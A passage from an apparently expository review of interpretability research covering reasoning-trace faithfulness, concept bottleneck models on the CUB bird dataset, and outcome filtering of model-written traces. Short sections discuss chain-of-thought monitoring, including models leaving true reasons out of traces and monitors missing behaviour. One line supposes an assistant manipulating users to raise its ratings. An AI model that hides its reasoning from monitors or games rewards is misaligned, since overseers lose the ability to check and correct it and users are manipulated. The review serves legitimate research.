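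Still, a trace doesn't have to be valid to be useful. Puduppully and colleagues also trained models on traces in which the words and numbers in the first 30% of sentences were scrambled. None of these models' traces passed the check, yet the models got 74.9% of the 15-operation problems right, compared with 24.7% for models with no trace. The scrambled sentences still contained the numbers, so the models may have been using them in a form people can't read.

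Even for models trained only on valid traces, the share of correct answers with an invalid trace rose from 0.5% on problems with 15 operations to 31.6% on problems with 23. About half of the invalid traces on the 23-operation problems had correct arithmetic and failed only because a step used the wrong quantity or a name that wasn't in the problem. Filtering traces by their final answer therefore becomes less reliable as problems get harder, as Zhang and colleagues' hand checks also suggested.

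### Which property matters for what

Genuine reasoning is best defined as a trace that the model worked out from the question to the answer, and on which the answer depends. Post-hoc rationalisation is a trace that justifies an answer already fixed by other means. Either can be sound or unsound. Answer dependence is a matter of degree, measured by how much the final answer changes when someone alters the trace or cuts it short. High dependence is evidence that a trace is faithful but doesn't prove it, because the trace may carry information in a hidden code or omit some of the reasoning.

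To improve accuracy, a trace has to help the model reach the answer, but it doesn't have to be strictly sound. In the maths experiments, though, the models that handled longer problems were those trained on correct or nearly correct traces.

The kind of trace that works as an explanation depends on what someone wants explained. A pupil who asks why the numbers from 1 to 87 add up to 3,828 needs a sound trace, whether the model worked out the answer that way or already knew it. An engineer who asks why the model gave that answer needs a faithful trace, which shows how the model reached it, even if that exposes a mistake.

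For oversight, it matters most whether the model's answer depends on its trace. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) sets out an argument that Emmons and colleagues made in 2025. A model that already has its answer can leave the true reason out of the trace. If the task is too hard to solve without writing, the model has to write out the necessary steps, where a monitor can read them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found support for this when it gave models clues to questions they couldn't otherwise answer. According to METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025), when a model needed its trace to use a clue, the trace almost always contained enough information for an automated monitor to detect that use.

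Knowing whether a trace is sound is less useful to an overseer than knowing whether the answer depends on it, since a plan to cheat can be logical. But even a trace the answer depends on may not contain what the overseer is looking for. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports cases in which the answer demonstrably depended on the trace and the monitor still missed the behaviour it was meant to catch.

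## Concept labels copied from the class

A concept bottleneck model's answer always depends on its attribute scores, but a score named "black wing" may have nothing to do with wings. This can happen when developers copy the attribute labels from the class, and most of the evidence on how often it does comes from one collection of bird photographs.

### How the birds got their attributes

Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB) contains 11,788 photographs of 200 species. One crowdworker per photograph marked 312 attributes as present or absent and rated their certainty about each, from 1 (not visible) to 4 (definite). The dataset also records where 15 body parts appear in each photograph.

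The workers weren't bird experts, and many of the attributes are hard to tell apart. Koh and colleagues mention species whose bellies some workers called red and others rufous, a reddish brown. To remove this noise, they took the workers' majority vote within each species, then dropped every attribute that fewer than 10 species had after the vote, which left 112. They knew the resulting labels were approximate, because parts are sometimes hidden and in some species the sexes or age groups look different. But they judged the labels mostly true for these birds, and their version became the standard one.

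Saralajew and colleagues compared the voted labels with the workers' original answers. The two agree on about 82% of image-attribute pairs. In almost two-thirds of the mismatches, a worker saw the attribute in the photograph but the vote removed it, for example because only a minority of that species' photographs show it. In the rest, the species usually has the attribute but the worker didn't see it in the photograph. Keeping only the answers that workers felt sure about discards 45% of the pairs and raises agreement to just 84%, so doubtful answers explain little of the disagreement.

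### A perfect score without looking

Each species in the voted data has a unique list of 112 answers. The accuracy figures suggest that real models do something close to the trick described earlier, naming the species and looking up its attributes. Koh and colleagues' models got about 97% of the voted attributes right, while a model that reported exactly what the workers saw would have scored only about 82%. Workers' mistakes account for some of the gap between 82% and 100%, so a perfect observer might beat 82%, but it still couldn't see parts of the bird that are hidden in the photo, such as a wing behind a branch.

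Saralajew and colleagues also trained a bottleneck model on the voted labels. It scored 94.6% against those labels and 81.1% against the workers' answers. A lookup table given the correct species would score about 82% against the workers' answers. Although the model had access to the photographs, it described individual birds no better than the table would.

They then tested how well the attributes alone could identify a species by training three kinds of classifier on only the workers' answers for each photograph. The best, a small neural network, named the right species 37.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% for guessing. Yet their ordinary bottleneck model reached 72.6%, and a concept embedding model, which represents each attribute by a vector as well as a score, reached 76.9%.

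Accuracy can exceed 37.5% because the workers made mistakes and a photograph shows details that a yes-or-no answer leaves out, such as the exact shade of a brown wing. Saralajew and colleagues treat the figure as the middle of a rough reference band. Still, about half of the models' accuracy has to come from something other than the recorded attributes.

### Leakage is a different fault

Researchers usually discuss this extra accuracy under the name of leakage. Write c for a bird's true attributes, ĉ for the scores that a model predicts and y for the species. Leakage is then

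I(y; ĉ | c)

which is the information that the scores carry about the species beyond what the true attributes carry. Unlike circularity, it can occur even when the labels are good.

The knee X-rays show this, because radiologists labelled them one by one. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) shrank the bottleneck to a single clinical finding and used it to predict the arthritis grade, which runs from 0 to 3. A predictor given the radiologists' true value had a root mean square error of 0.59 to 0.80, depending on the finding. Models that learned both stages together, predicting a score for the finding from the X-ray and the grade from that score, had errors of 0.44 to 0.50. A score that contained only the finding couldn't predict the grade better than the finding itself, so joint training must have put other information about the grade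 into the score. Training the two stages separately gave errors about as large as those of the predictor with the true values.

Separate training doesn't always prevent leakage, however. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) had a model tell odd from even handwritten digits using two attributes, "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed all the 4s and 5s from the data, so the true value of both attributes was always "no" and a classifier given those true values could only guess. They trained the first stage without reference to odd and even, yet the second stage still got 69% right from the first stage's two probabilities. A 9 looks more like a 4 than a 0 does, so the probability of "is a 4" gives a good deal of information about the digit even when it isn't a 4.

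The LessWrong post *universality and hidden information in concept bottleneck* reports that bottleneck models trained end to end on CUB also store extra information in their attribute scores. They encode it very similarly across training runs, mostly in attributes that seldom vary.

Two papers from 2025 proposed ways to measure leakage. Parisini, Chakraborti and Harbron (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, proposed one score for leaked information about the class and another for leaked information about other attributes. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) checked its measure on artificial data in which the researchers controlled the amount of leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, writes the two kinds as inequalities. For attribute i, there is leakage about the class if I(ĉᵢ; y) > I(cᵢ;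 y), and leakage about another attribute j if I(ĉᵢ; cⱼ) > I(cᵢ; cⱼ).

Copied labels can hide leakage from the definition given above. Conditional information can never exceed the uncertainty that it could remove:

I(y; ĉ | c) ≤ H(y | c)

If c is the full list of voted attributes, it already identifies the species, so H(y | c) is zero and measured leakage is zero whatever the model does. Even a model that recognised only the species and ignored features such as wings and beaks would pass. The inequalities for single attributes avoid this problem because one attribute doesn't identify a species. Using the workers' answers as c also avoids it, because those answers don't identify most species with certainty.

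### Where the extra accuracy comes from

Saralajew and colleagues first checked whether the species prediction goes through the scores that a user can see. They froze each trained model and fitted a simple linear classifier to predict the species from its attribute scores. For the ordinary bottleneck model, this classifier reached 69.0% accuracy, close to the model's own 72.6%. For the concept embedding model, it reached 69.7%, compared with 76.9% for the model itself and 75.0% for a classifier fitted to the hidden vectors. The gap was wider when they trained the embedding model on the workers' answers, with 52.2% accuracy from the scores and 67.5% from the model itself. Part of that model's decision therefore bypasses the scores, but the scores also contain far more information about the species than one would expect from the 37.5% figure.

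To find out how it does this, the researchers varied how much of the photograph could influence each score. ResNet50, an ordinary image network, can use the whole picture. A BagNet computes its features from small square patches, and its score for an attribute is the value from the best-matching patch. The input images were 224 pixels wide, and all four models in the table were trained only on voted attributes, not on species.

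| What a score can draw on | Voted attributes correct | Species accuracy recovered from the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Whole photograph | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| A patch of 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| A patch of 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| A patch of 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 15.9% |

So most of the species information in the scores came from evidence too spread out to fit in one patch. Training the 33-pixel model on the species as well raised the last figure to 55%, but cut the scores' accuracy on the attributes they were named after from 90.4% to 70.6%.

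The 33-pixel model's 43% is close to 37.5%, but that match is weaker evidence than it seems that the model carries only about as much information as the attributes do. Small patches also make attributes harder to detect, and the researchers acknowledge that swapping networks may change more than the patch size. When they trained the same model on the workers' answers, only 25% was recoverable. Even a score that draws on a single small patch can draw on the wrong one.

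### Heads in place of wings

Margeloiu and colleagues had already seen signs of this in saliency maps, which colour the pixels that most affect a score. For "wing pattern" the map covered the whole bird, and for "leg colour" it missed the leg. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) found that attributes with similar scores often had similar maps, and warned that a user who sees only one of these maps might think the model had used the right evidence. However, saliency maps may be unreliable, and Margeloiu and colleagues suspected that existing methods might not suit bottleneck models.

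The patch model computes each score from a known patch, so nobody has to estimate where the score came from. Saralajew and colleagues trained one copy of the model on the voted labels and another on the workers' answers, then counted how often the patch lay within about 34 pixels of the body part the attribute describes.

| Part described | Voted labels | Workers' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Head or bill | 80% | 59% |
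| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

With voted labels, the model mostly found body, wing and tail attributes on the head. A bird's head is a very good clue to its species, so if every photograph of a species has the same 112 labels, the head is a good clue to all of them. The workers' answers weakened this effect but didn't remove it. In a stricter test, the researchers took pairs of attributes with the same description on different parts and checked whether the patch was nearer to the right part. It was nearer 51.9% of the time with voted labels, barely above the 50% expected by chance, and 56.9% of the time with the workers' answers.

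*On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) applies a related check to ordinary bottleneck models, comparing the region behind each score with the annotated part of the bird. Saralajew and colleagues report that most attributes failed the check in all eight image networks it covered.

Researchers can also test what a score depends on by hiding the relevant part and checking whether the score changes. When Saralajew and colleagues blurred that part, the patch model's score fell by an average of 0.437 on a scale from −1 to 1, 0.355 more than when they blurred a random area. Blurring the head cut the scores of head attributes by 0.755, but blurring other parts cut the scores of their attributes by only 0.135.

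The concept embedding model's attribute scores hardly changed. On a scale from 0 to 1, they fell by 0.034, only 0.017 more than with a random blur. Yet the same blurring changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases, and somebody watching the attribute scores would have had no warning or explanation. The drops in score aren't comparable with the patch model's because the scales and the photographs differ.

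Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, blacked out parts of the image instead. In an ordinary bottleneck model trained on CUB, covering the relevant part changed a score by 0.113 on average, and covering an irrelevant part changed it by 0.107. On photographs of everyday scenes, where annotators marked attributes in each picture and the attributes are objects such as bowls and spoons, the figures were 0.144 and 0.095. The gap is wider there, but bowls and spoons are also easier to tell apart than a bird's throat and breast.

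Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023), in *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, edited the bill out of a bird photograph, and their models still gave confident scores for the bill's colour, length and shape. Scores for two of these three attributes stayed high after the researchers removed the entire head, so the head can't be the models' only substitute for the bill.

This undermines the main practical benefit of bottleneck models, that users can correct them. Suppose a birder sees that a bill is straight and changes the score for "curved bill". If that score has really been tracking the species, the second stage has learned to treat it as evidence about the species. It will treat the correction the same way, though the birder meant only to describe the bill. Koh and colleagues found that corrections improved accuracy a lot on CUB, but they took the corrected values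 from the voted table, so each correction also passed on part of the species' own list. They corrected only attributes that were visible in the photograph, and still called the results optimistic.

### Accurate labels that teach the wrong thing

CUB's voted labels are circular, but they are also wrong for many photographs, and some of the attributes are tiny. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2024) separates these problems using pictures of playing cards. Each picture shows three cards, the attributes are the cards, and the class is the poker hand they make. Every card is in plain view and every label is correct.

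In one version of the data, each type of hand nearly always came with its own fixed set of cards. A straight flush, for example, was always the two, three and four of hearts. The models got 99.99% of the card labels right, but for most cards the saliency maps didn't fall on the right card. A model can't learn which of three hearts is the two if they always appear together. When the researchers varied the combinations of cards more, 70–80% of the positive saliency for most cards fell on the right one. Even perfectly accurate labels can therefore fail to teach a model what an attribute looks like, so wrong labels are only part of the problem on CUB.

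The four of clubs was an exception. In the fixed version, it appeared in both the three of a kind and the straight, with different cards each time, and the models learned to find it. Models can therefore learn an attribute that several classes share in different combinations, even when its labels come from the class.

The same researchers made a class-level version of the chest X-ray collection CheXpert by keeping only images with the most common combination of findings. Models trained on it used much the same area of the chest for every finding. Models trained on the original labels used different areas for different findings, though at best just under 40% of their saliency fell inside the regions radiologists outlined.

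Heidemann and colleagues measured how much variation a model needs to tell two concepts apart. They generated images of simple 3D shapes and varied how often a ring and a many-sided ball appeared together. On test images without the correlation, the models' accuracy on the ball fell only when the correlation in training reached about 0.9, or a somewhat lower correlation with less training data. When the two shapes always appeared together in training, accuracy was 99.5% for the ring and 43.1% for the ball, because the models had learned to detect the ring and used it to predict both shapes.

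That result is less reassuring for CUB than it sounds, even though only 119 of the 5,095 attribute pairs that they examined have a correlation above 0.6. Correlations between pairs of attributes don't show whether the species determines them. A yellow belly and a hooked bill may be almost unrelated across the 200 species, yet in the voted data the species determines all 112 attributes, including these two.

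### Attributes that mean nothing

A direct way to test whether the attributes' names matter is to replace the attributes with meaningless ones. The lookup solution doesn't require the table to be true. If someone filled in the 112 answers for each species by tossing coins, a model that recognised every species would still score 100% on them. The species would also remain distinguishable, since eight yes-or-no answers allow 256 combinations and there are only 200 species. A model could therefore have high accuracy on both attributes and species even though the attributes described nothing.

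Mahinpei and colleagues tried something similar on handwritten digits. They defined each attribute by a random plane through the space of possible images, so "yes" meant only that an image lay on one side of the plane. The models' scores for these attributes still captured much of how the images differed, and the scores' advantage over yes-or-no answers grew as the researchers added attributes. Even a modest number of yes-or-no answers held more information than one might expect. A bottleneck model's accuracy therefore isn't evidence that its attributes are the ones that matter.

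Rounding the scores helps in simple cases. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) used artificial data whose attributes carry no information about the class. Unrounded scores still gave high accuracy, but rounding them to yes or no lowered it to near 50%, which is chance. Given the result with random planes, though, rounding is unlikely to be enough with 112 attributes.

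Attributes written by language models need the same scrutiny. In "label-free" bottleneck models, a language model lists attributes for each class name, and developers use the list in place of human labels. Raman and colleagues tested one on CUB, where it named the species correctly 74.6% of the time, compared with 67.1% for their ordinary bottleneck model. But covering an irrelevant part of the bird changed the model's scores almost as much (0.052) as covering the relevant part (0.053). Furby and colleagues point to a published example in which such a model gave "long tail with white stripes" as an attribute of a bird whose tail wasn't visible. The language model had never seen the photograph, but it presumably knew what the species looks like.

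### The case for copied labels

Copied labels can be used where per-photograph labels can't. Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009), in *Learning to Detect Unseen Object Classes by Between-Class Attribute Transfer*, set out to recognise animals for which they had no training photographs. The method trains attribute detectors on known animals, describes each new animal by a list of attributes, and picks the animal whose list best fits the detectors' output. A model that had only memorised the known species couldn't identify a new one. The list has to describe the class as a whole, because there are no photographs of the new animal to label.

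Koh and colleagues provide some evidence that models learn things from voted labels that carry over between species. They cut the birds out of their photographs and gave each species its own type of background in training, such as a forest path, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. An ordinary classifier misnamed 62.7% of the birds, and a jointly trained bottleneck model misnamed 48.2%. Their explanation is that many species have black wings, so black wings appear against many backgrounds and the background is a poor clue to them.

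This is a good argument for copied labels as an aid to classification but a weaker one for them as explanations, because a detector can work on new species without using the right part of the bird. If several black-winged species share a head shape, a black-wing detector that responds to the head may also work on their relatives. Success with unseen classes shows that the scores generalise, but finding out what they depend on still requires covering or blurring parts of the bird.

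Espinosa Zarlenga defends leakage rather than copied labels. His argument is that lists of attributes are nearly always incomplete. A model that can use only "has fur" and "has four legs" can't identify a reptile reliably if nobody thought to include scales. It then has to get the missing information from the image by some other route or be inaccurate. He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. The leftover part of the model's representation, R, has to supply what the attributes lack:

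I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

and each attribute's own information has to stay in a separate component, so that a user can correct the attribute without disturbing the rest. He encourages this with an extra training term that penalises wrong species predictions made after someone has set all the attributes to their true values.

He tested the idea on CUB with only 22 attributes. A model with 500 unlabelled units beside the attributes named the species correctly 73.3% of the time, compared with 47.6% for a model designed to prevent leakage. The leaky model predicted the attributes almost as well as the model without leakage, and it improved when he corrected them. For a typical species, the leaky model shared 4.3 of its five most heavily weighted inputs with the model without leakage. Two models without leakage that differed only in their random starting point shared 4.5. Without the extra training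 term, the overlap was 2.0, and some leaky models hardly responded to corrections.

So leakage doesn't have to ruin a bottleneck model, and removing it can greatly reduce accuracy. Saralajew and colleagues agree, but they add that a developer has to know where the extra information comes from before calling it benign. None of Espinosa Zarlenga's measures checks which part of the photograph produced a score. Copied labels also make it harder to tell when his argument applies. He formally defines a list of attributes as complete if the image adds almost no information about the class once the attributes are known. The full voted list for CUB easily meets this definition because it identifies every species, but the workers' answers to the same 112 questions are far from meeting it.

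The last defence of copied labels is Koh and colleagues' original one, that per-photograph labels are noisy. This is true. Saralajew and colleagues found photographs showing only a bird's head for which a worker had marked body and tail attributes. Training on the workers' noisy answers instead of the voted labels lowered species accuracy from 72.6% to 58.2% for the ordinary bottleneck model and from 76.9% to 67.5% for the embedding model.

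However, models trained on the noisy labels learned more about where to find an attribute, as the higher figures for bodies and wings show, and lost surprisingly little information about each species. Bottleneck models trained on the workers' answers matched the voted labels 84% of the time, whereas models trained on the voted labels matched the workers' answers 81% of the time. A developer who only wants to name birds has good reason to prefer the voted labels, but the noisier labels seem better for a birder who will read and correct the scores, even though species accuracy is 14 points lower.

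## Reasoning traces kept because the answer was right

An outcome filter tests each example separately, unlike an attribute label copied from a bird's species, but it checks only the last line of the trace. How much a developer can infer about the earlier lines depends mostly on how often bad reasoning leads to a right answer.

### The loop

The best-known version of the method comes from Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, in *STaR* (2022), short for Self-Taught Reasoner. They had thousands of questions with answers but only about ten with written-out reasoning, and used the ten to produce more:

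1. The model sees the worked examples and a new question, then writes its own reasoning and an answer.
2. A program compares the answer with the key and keeps the trace only if they match.
3. The developers fine-tune the original model on the kept traces.
4. The fine-tuned model goes back to step 1, and the loop continues until accuracy stops rising.

In this loop, the model can't learn from questions it never gets right, so the researchers also let it retry failed questions after showing it the correct answer. Trained with both the loop and these retries, a model with six billion parameters scored 72.5% on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, compared with 73.0% for a fine-tuned model 30 times larger.

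Zelikman and colleagues explicitly assume that traces leading to correct answers are better than those leading to wrong ones. They also count it as an advantage that nobody has to check the new traces.

Today the filter is common in distillation, where a stronger "teacher" model writes the traces and a smaller "student" trains on them. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes current pipelines as generally relying on this filter, which it calls rejection sampling. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used it to build a maths dataset in *Closing the Data Loop*. They collected 11.4 million problems and removed duplicates, problems that also appear in standard tests, and problems with answers that a program can't easily check. They then dropped every problem that a small model solved in any of four attempts, and every problem that a stronger model failed in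 all five of its attempts, which left about 460,000. A teacher model wrote five traces for each remaining problem, and the dataset includes only the traces that a separate checking model judged to match the reference answer.

Checking a trace's final answer against a reference can't establish that the steps before it are sound, though Gao and colleagues conclude that this check ensures the reasoning is logically sound. *ReThinker* (2026), which describes a system for scientific questions, similarly discards wrong-answer traces so that the model doesn't inherit "erroneous reasoning".

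### Why reinforcement learning selects the same traces

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers looks different from this loop but makes the same selection. Suppose a model answers question x with a trace r̂ and an answer ŷ, and the correct answer is y. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the model's parameters should move in the direction

E[ 1(ŷ = y) × ∇ log p(ŷ, r̂ | x) ]

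where E is the average over the model's attempts. The term 1(ŷ = y) is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The other term is the change in the parameters that makes this trace and answer more likely, which is the same change that fine-tuning on the trace would make. Multiplying by 0 removes every trace with a wrong answer, just as the filter does. Zelikman and colleagues point out that their loop approximates this formula. It differs by taking one high-probability trace per question instead of a random sample, and by making several updates on the same batch of traces.

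Newer methods, such as the one used to train *DeepSeek-R1*, also make traces with wrong answers less likely, but they still give the same weight to every trace that reaches the right answer to a given question.

### What one pass of the filter achieves

Let π be the share of sound traces among all those the model writes. Let a be the probability that a sound trace passes the filter, and g the probability that an unsound one does. By Bayes' rule, the share of sound traces among those kept is

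πa / (πa + (1 − π)g)

The invented cases below set a to 0.95 rather than 1, because answer keys contain mistakes and programs sometimes misread a correct answer. Each case starts with 1,000 traces.

| Case | π | g | Sound traces kept | Unsound traces kept | Sound share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem with a free-form answer | 0.30 | 0.05 | 285 | 35 | 89% |
| Question with four options | 0.30 | 0.25 | 285 | 175 | 62% |
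| Hard problem with a free-form answer | 0.02 | 0.05 | 19 | 49 | 28% |

In the top row, the filter raises the share of sound traces from 30% to 89%. With four options, an unsound trace can pass by luck a quarter of the time, so more than a third of the kept traces are unsound.

The hard problem is less intuitive, because the filter is just as discriminating there as in the top row. This is easier to see if the formula is written as odds:

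sound : unsound after the filter = (sound : unsound before) × a/g

In both free-form cases a/g is 19, so the filter multiplies the odds that a trace is sound by 19. On the hard problem, this raises the odds from 1:49 to 19:49, so most kept traces are still unsound. With these values of a and g, that happens whenever fewer than 5% of the original traces are sound.

An average over a whole dataset can hide this. If half the problems are like the top row and half like the bottom row, 78% of the kept traces are sound. The hard problems supply only 18% of the kept traces but 58% of the unsound ones.

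The formula gives developers a good reason to avoid multiple-choice questions. Gao and colleagues removed these and true-or-false questions because lucky guesses inflate performance, but removing them should also leave fewer unsound traces in the training data. Their preference for hard problems probably lowers π, which would leave more unsound traces, though a strong teacher raises π again. CommonsenseQA, which the original loop used, has five options per question. If 30% of the traces were sound and the rest ended in random guesses, about a third of the kept traces would be unsound.

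A shortcut can be worse than guessing. If all the unsound traces use one that always gives the right answer, g is 1, and the filter slightly lowers the share of sound traces, from 30% to 29%. This analysis covers a single pass, and repeating the loop changes π and g.

### The experiment on grade-school problems

Uesato and colleagues were the first to compare outcome and process supervision thoroughly on a language task. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K word problems in two main ways. One version imitated the dataset's human-written solutions. The other went through the STaR loop, which started from five worked examples, generated 96 traces per problem and trained the model on those with correct answers. The loop required only the final answer to each problem as a label, which is one to four tokens long, while a written solution takes hundreds.

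For each test problem, the researchers sampled 96 solutions, took the most common answer, and picked one of the solutions that gave it. For each model, annotators then checked the steps of 200 solutions that reached the correct answer.

| Training | Wrong final answers | Flawed traces among correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating human solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Outcome filter | 23.5% | 19.8% |
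| Human solutions, then outcome filter | 20.2% | 12.1% |

The model trained on filtered traces got nearly as many answers right as one trained on human solutions, and the traces were far cheaper to obtain. But its correct answers came with flawed reasoning much more often. It also produced the face-mask solution with "2 days in a day". The researchers apparently expected this problem, since they didn't reuse traces from early rounds of the loop, which they said contained many errors they didn't want the model to imitate.

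The figures for flawed traces are noisy because each averages two raters who often disagreed. The filter does worse than human solutions whether we count only errors that both raters marked (7.9% against 4.8%) or errors that either rater marked (31.7% against 18.0%). The raters had the reference solution beside them, and every solution in this measure had the right answer, so they may have been too lenient with the steps. The true rates could be higher, though it's hard to see why leniency would favour one model over the other.

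A bigger complication is that people wrote one set of traces and a model wrote the other, so part of the gap may reflect better examples rather than how the traces were selected. The bottom row of the table is a cleaner test of the filter, since it starts from the model that had already imitated human solutions. Adding the filter there reduced wrong answers by about two points. The rate of flawed traces rose slightly, but the rise wasn't statistically significant. This is what one would expect if the filter treats all traces with correct answers alike, because training on them doesn't directly favor sound reasoning over flawed reasoning.

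The results also allow a rough estimate of g. Out of 1,000 solutions from the model trained with the filter, 235 would have wrong answers and about 151 would have correct answers with flawed reasoning. If every wrong answer came from a flawed trace, there would be about 386 flawed traces, and 39% of them would have reached the right answer. Voting inflates this figure because it tends to pick the right answer whether or not the reasoning is sound. Even so, the 5% in the invented cases looks too low for problems like these.

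### A reward model that checked the steps

The same experiment gives the best evidence that outcome labels can do better than this. Uesato and colleagues replaced the plain vote with the outcome reward model (ORM) whose scores had matched human step labels better than its own training labels. When they used it to choose among the 96 solutions from the model that imitated people, flawed traces fell from 11.4% to 4.4%, close to the 3.5% they got with a process reward model (PRM) trained on human step labels.

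These percentages cover only solutions with correct answers, so the ORM couldn't have produced the drop just by recognising correct answers. It must have favoured solutions with better steps.

The ORM also worked as a training signal. 12.4% of the correct answers had flawed traces when the ORM only chose among finished solutions from the model trained with the filter, compared with 5.5% when the researchers instead used its scores to select the traces for training.

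The ORM probably does better than the filter because it doesn't have the answer key. The filter only compares two numbers, whereas the ORM has to predict from the solution whether the answer is correct, so the quality of the steps is useful evidence.

The ORM may do worse outside mathematics, where bad behaviour can improve the outcome. For example, the researchers suggest that manipulating users might raise an assistant's satisfaction ratings. In the formula, g could then be larger than a, and the filter would select for the behaviour the developer wants to avoid.

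Sounder traces had some practical value beyond readability. When the system could decline to answer the 30% of questions where the reward model was least confident, errors fell about fivefold for the model trained on human solutions but only threefold for the one trained with the filter. The researchers suggest that reward models can judge confidence better when the steps are reliable. But on a set of harder pre-algebra problems, the models got 60–70% of answers wrong, with no clear trend by type of supervision.

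### Flawed traces in published datasets

The face-mask solution is a model's output, but similar mistakes appear in widely used training data. *EntroCoT* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from MetaMathQA, a set of 395,000 maths questions with solutions. Jerry takes two antacids that weigh 2 grams each and are 5% zinc, then x antacids that weigh 1 gram each and are 15% zinc, for a total of 650 milligrams of zinc. What is x?

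The two larger antacids contain 0.2 grams of zinc in total, so 0.2 + 0.15x = 0.65, and the number of smaller antacids, x, is 3. The dataset's solution counts only one of the larger antacids and gets x = 3.67. It then reasons that Jerry can't take a fraction of an antacid, rounds down, and answers 3. An outcome filter would keep this solution because the final answer is correct, and a student model that imitated it would learn to round an impossible result to a plausible one.

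In another example, a table shows when three people are unavailable, and the question asks which day most of them can attend a meeting. The solution miscounts the absences on three of the five days but still correctly picks Wednesday. Counting absences is a valid way to answer the question, so the mistakes are in the counts. Li and colleagues instead blame a misreading of the question, which shows that researchers can mislabel bad steps even when they are looking for them.

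Li and colleagues tested whether such traces do harm by cutting each solution into segments and removing any solution with a segment that made a small model less likely to reach the right answer. This removed 13% of MetaMathQA and about 44% of NuminaMath, a larger collection. An eight-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the rest of NuminaMath averaged 35.2% on six maths tests, compared with 32.5% for one trained on all of it. For a smaller Qwen model, the filtering raised the average from 40.9% to 46.0%.

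These results suggest that some of the removed traces were harmful, but the removed share doesn't estimate how many were wrong, because the procedure can reject sound solutions that the small model couldn't follow. It also relies on the correct answer, so a step that reliably leads there for a bad reason would pass.

Wrong calculations are only one kind of flaw. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates errors within a step from errors in how the steps fit together, such as a missing step or many redundant ones. It warns that distillation can pass both kinds on to student models. The formula suggests that this risk grows as problems get harder and sound traces become rarer, which fits what Puduppully and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues found.

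### Does discarding wrong answers help?

The filter can throw away useful traces as well as let bad ones through. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 have produced conflicting results on whether discarding wrong-answer traces improves a model.

Several results favour the filter. When Gao and colleagues trained the same model on 100,000 questions with verified or unverified traces, verification raised its average score from 75.0% to 77.0%. Nearly all the improvement was on harder tests, with 3.8 points on olympiad problems and 0.1 on GSM8K. *daVinci-Agency* (2026) reports a much larger effect for a model trained on its own agent traces. The model averaged 0.421 after training on 1,181 filtered traces and 0.205 after training on the same number of unfiltered ones, which was worse than before training. That filter was meant to select high-quality traces in general, so the result is only partly about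 final answers.

*Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) found that the benefit of training on filtered traces before preference training depended on the model. A model with eight billion parameters reached 42.8% with the filtered round and 37.1% without it. For a model with 27 billion parameters, the difference was only 0.8 points. These comparisons measure the effect of the whole extra round of training and don't isolate the effect of the filter.

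The largest set of controlled experiments found no benefit from keeping only answers judged correct. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) generated 63,200 answers to maths questions, applied various filters and trained a seven-billion-parameter model on 31,600 of the answers that remained. The model averaged 61.4% on maths tests when trained on answers that a GPT model had verified, 64.8% when trained on 31,600 picked at random, and 65.6% when trained on all 63,200. Mistakes by the GPT model may explain some of the loss from filtering. The researchers had filtered by correctness in an earlier release, but they did not do so for their final dataset of 1.2 million examples.

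Yu and colleagues went further and trained models only on traces with wrong answers. They had a small Qwen model write 16 traces for each of 3,000 maths problems, which gave 22,222 traces with correct answers and 25,778 with wrong ones. Models trained on the wrong set reached 97.7% of the accuracy of models trained on the correct set. They also improved on the training problems themselves, where a four-billion-parameter model gained 21.5 points, compared with 23.3 after training on the correct set. If the model had mainly memorised the wrong traces, it should have got worse on those problems.

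Their explanation is that the student learns habits such as breaking a problem down and keeping a long derivation in order. A trace can still teach these habits when an arithmetic slip makes its answer wrong. *Shape of Thought* (2025) also found that training only on traces with wrong answers improved reasoning, sometimes more than training on human-written solutions. It suggests that wrong traces often contain valid steps, and that model-written text is easier for another model to learn from because it resembles what the student would write itself. Having a model paraphrase the human solutions made them better training data, which supports the second idea.

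A wrong answer may be weak evidence against most of the steps in a trace, but correctness can still matter. In *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (2025), a student with 14 billion parameters scored 53.5% after training only on correct traces, 50.3% after training only on incorrect ones, and 50.0% after training on all of them. With a smaller student and teacher, training only on incorrect traces worked better than training on all of them.

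### The cost of losing hard problems

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) also found, in *Hint Tuning*, that keeping only traces with correct answers can hurt performance. To shorten a model's reasoning, they tested how much of each trace a second model needed to reach the answer, then trained the first model on traces trimmed to that length. Training on all 1,000 traces gave 50.0% on AIME25 and 53.3% on HMMT25, both mathematics competitions. Training only on the 421 traces with correct answers gave 43.3% and 33.3%.

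The filter had mostly removed long, exploratory attempts at difficult problems. The standard deviation of trace length fell from about 36,300 tokens to 8,300. Fan and colleagues argue that the model lost the examples most relevant to hard questions.

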